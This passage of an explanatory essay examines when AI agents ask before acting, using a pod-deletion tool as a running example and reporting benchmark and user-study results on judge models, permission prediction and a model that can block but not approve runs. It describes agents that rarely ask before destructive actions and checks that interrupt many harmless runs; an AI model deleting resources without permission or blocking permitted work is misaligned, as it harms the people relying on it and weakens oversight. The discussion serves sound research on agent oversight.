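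Agreement with people can also be misleading. Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule that agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But the benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one important respect, such as whether a deleted file can be recovered, and the rule gave different answers within only nine of those pairs. A judge like this could seem accurate on Ana's daily runs and still miss the change from four pods to sixty, because the command contains the same words.

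Every model asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when carrying out the task. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Still, the result is some reason to have a separate model review each proposed run instead of leaving the agent to decide when to ask.

The wording of the agent's question also affects whether it acts on a yes. When the models had simply asked for permission, the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" led to the action in 117 of 120 cases. When the question offered an alternative, the same reply led to the action only 65% of the time. If Ana's agent asked "Should I delete all sixty pods, or only the 45 with controllers?", a yes would not make clear which option was approved.

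The models did much better with written rules. Pochampally gave three of them explicit policies that determined the right decision, and their accuracy was between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. They made six errors, all unnecessary questions. The cases were simple and artificial, but the results suggest that current models are much better at applying stated limits than at guessing unstated ones.

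### Predicting the user's answer

A system could also learn each person's preferences from their earlier answers, as researchers have tried with phone permissions. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people what personal data an agent could share for tasks such as booking a trip or filing taxes. They then trained a system to predict each person's answers from their earlier choices and those of similar people.

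The system was right 85.1% of the time, but it wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Its accuracy depended heavily on having a history of the person's answers. Without any history, it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than granting every request, which would have been right 69.3% of the time. With answers from one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

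When the system decided only the requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these were only 25.9% of the total. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of those wrong, and leave the other 741 to the user, so a system that asks only when unsure can still ask most of the time. If it decided all 1,000, the user would see no prompts, but about 149 decisions would be wrong.

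The test also left out the hardest cases, those in which people wanted the agent to ask again. Participants could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for this time only. Wu and colleagues tested predictions only of the "always" and "never" answers, which on average made up less than half of the total.

As in the phone studies, people whose answers varied were the hardest to predict. One participant readily shared data about travel and health but usually refused for finance and shopping, and the system was right about that person only 49% of the time. Ana is likely to be hard to predict too if she readily approves runs on the test cluster but not in production. The study covers sharing data, while her tool deletes things, so the study's error rates may not apply to it.

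### Letting the model refuse but not permit

These error rates are too high for a model's guess to replace a written limit on a tool that deletes things. Ana might not notice a wrong guess in time to correct it. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated ways that agents depart from what people expect, and they considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

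A model could still be a useful extra check on runs that meet all of Ana's conditions. It could stop such a run and ask her, but it couldn't allow a run that failed a condition. Progent treats changes to its policies in a similar way. If the model missed a problem, Ana would be no worse off than with the written limits alone, provided she didn't loosen them because she trusted the model.

This could help catch cases where the tool would serve a different purpose. Suppose a colleague asks Ana's agent to clear crashed pods before a quality review, and a test run happens to have stalled at the time. Running the tool could then meet all nine conditions. A model that had read the request might notice that it was about the review, not the test, and ask Ana first.

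The extra check would also stop some harmless runs. At the 0.4% rate from Anthropic's March test, it would interrupt about one harmless run in 200, which Ana would hardly notice. If it held back as often as the models in DelegationBench, it would interrupt about 40 or more of every 200, and she would probably turn it off. Her company could estimate the rate by trying the check on a few weeks of ordinary runs without letting it stop any, then counting the harmless ones it would have blocked.
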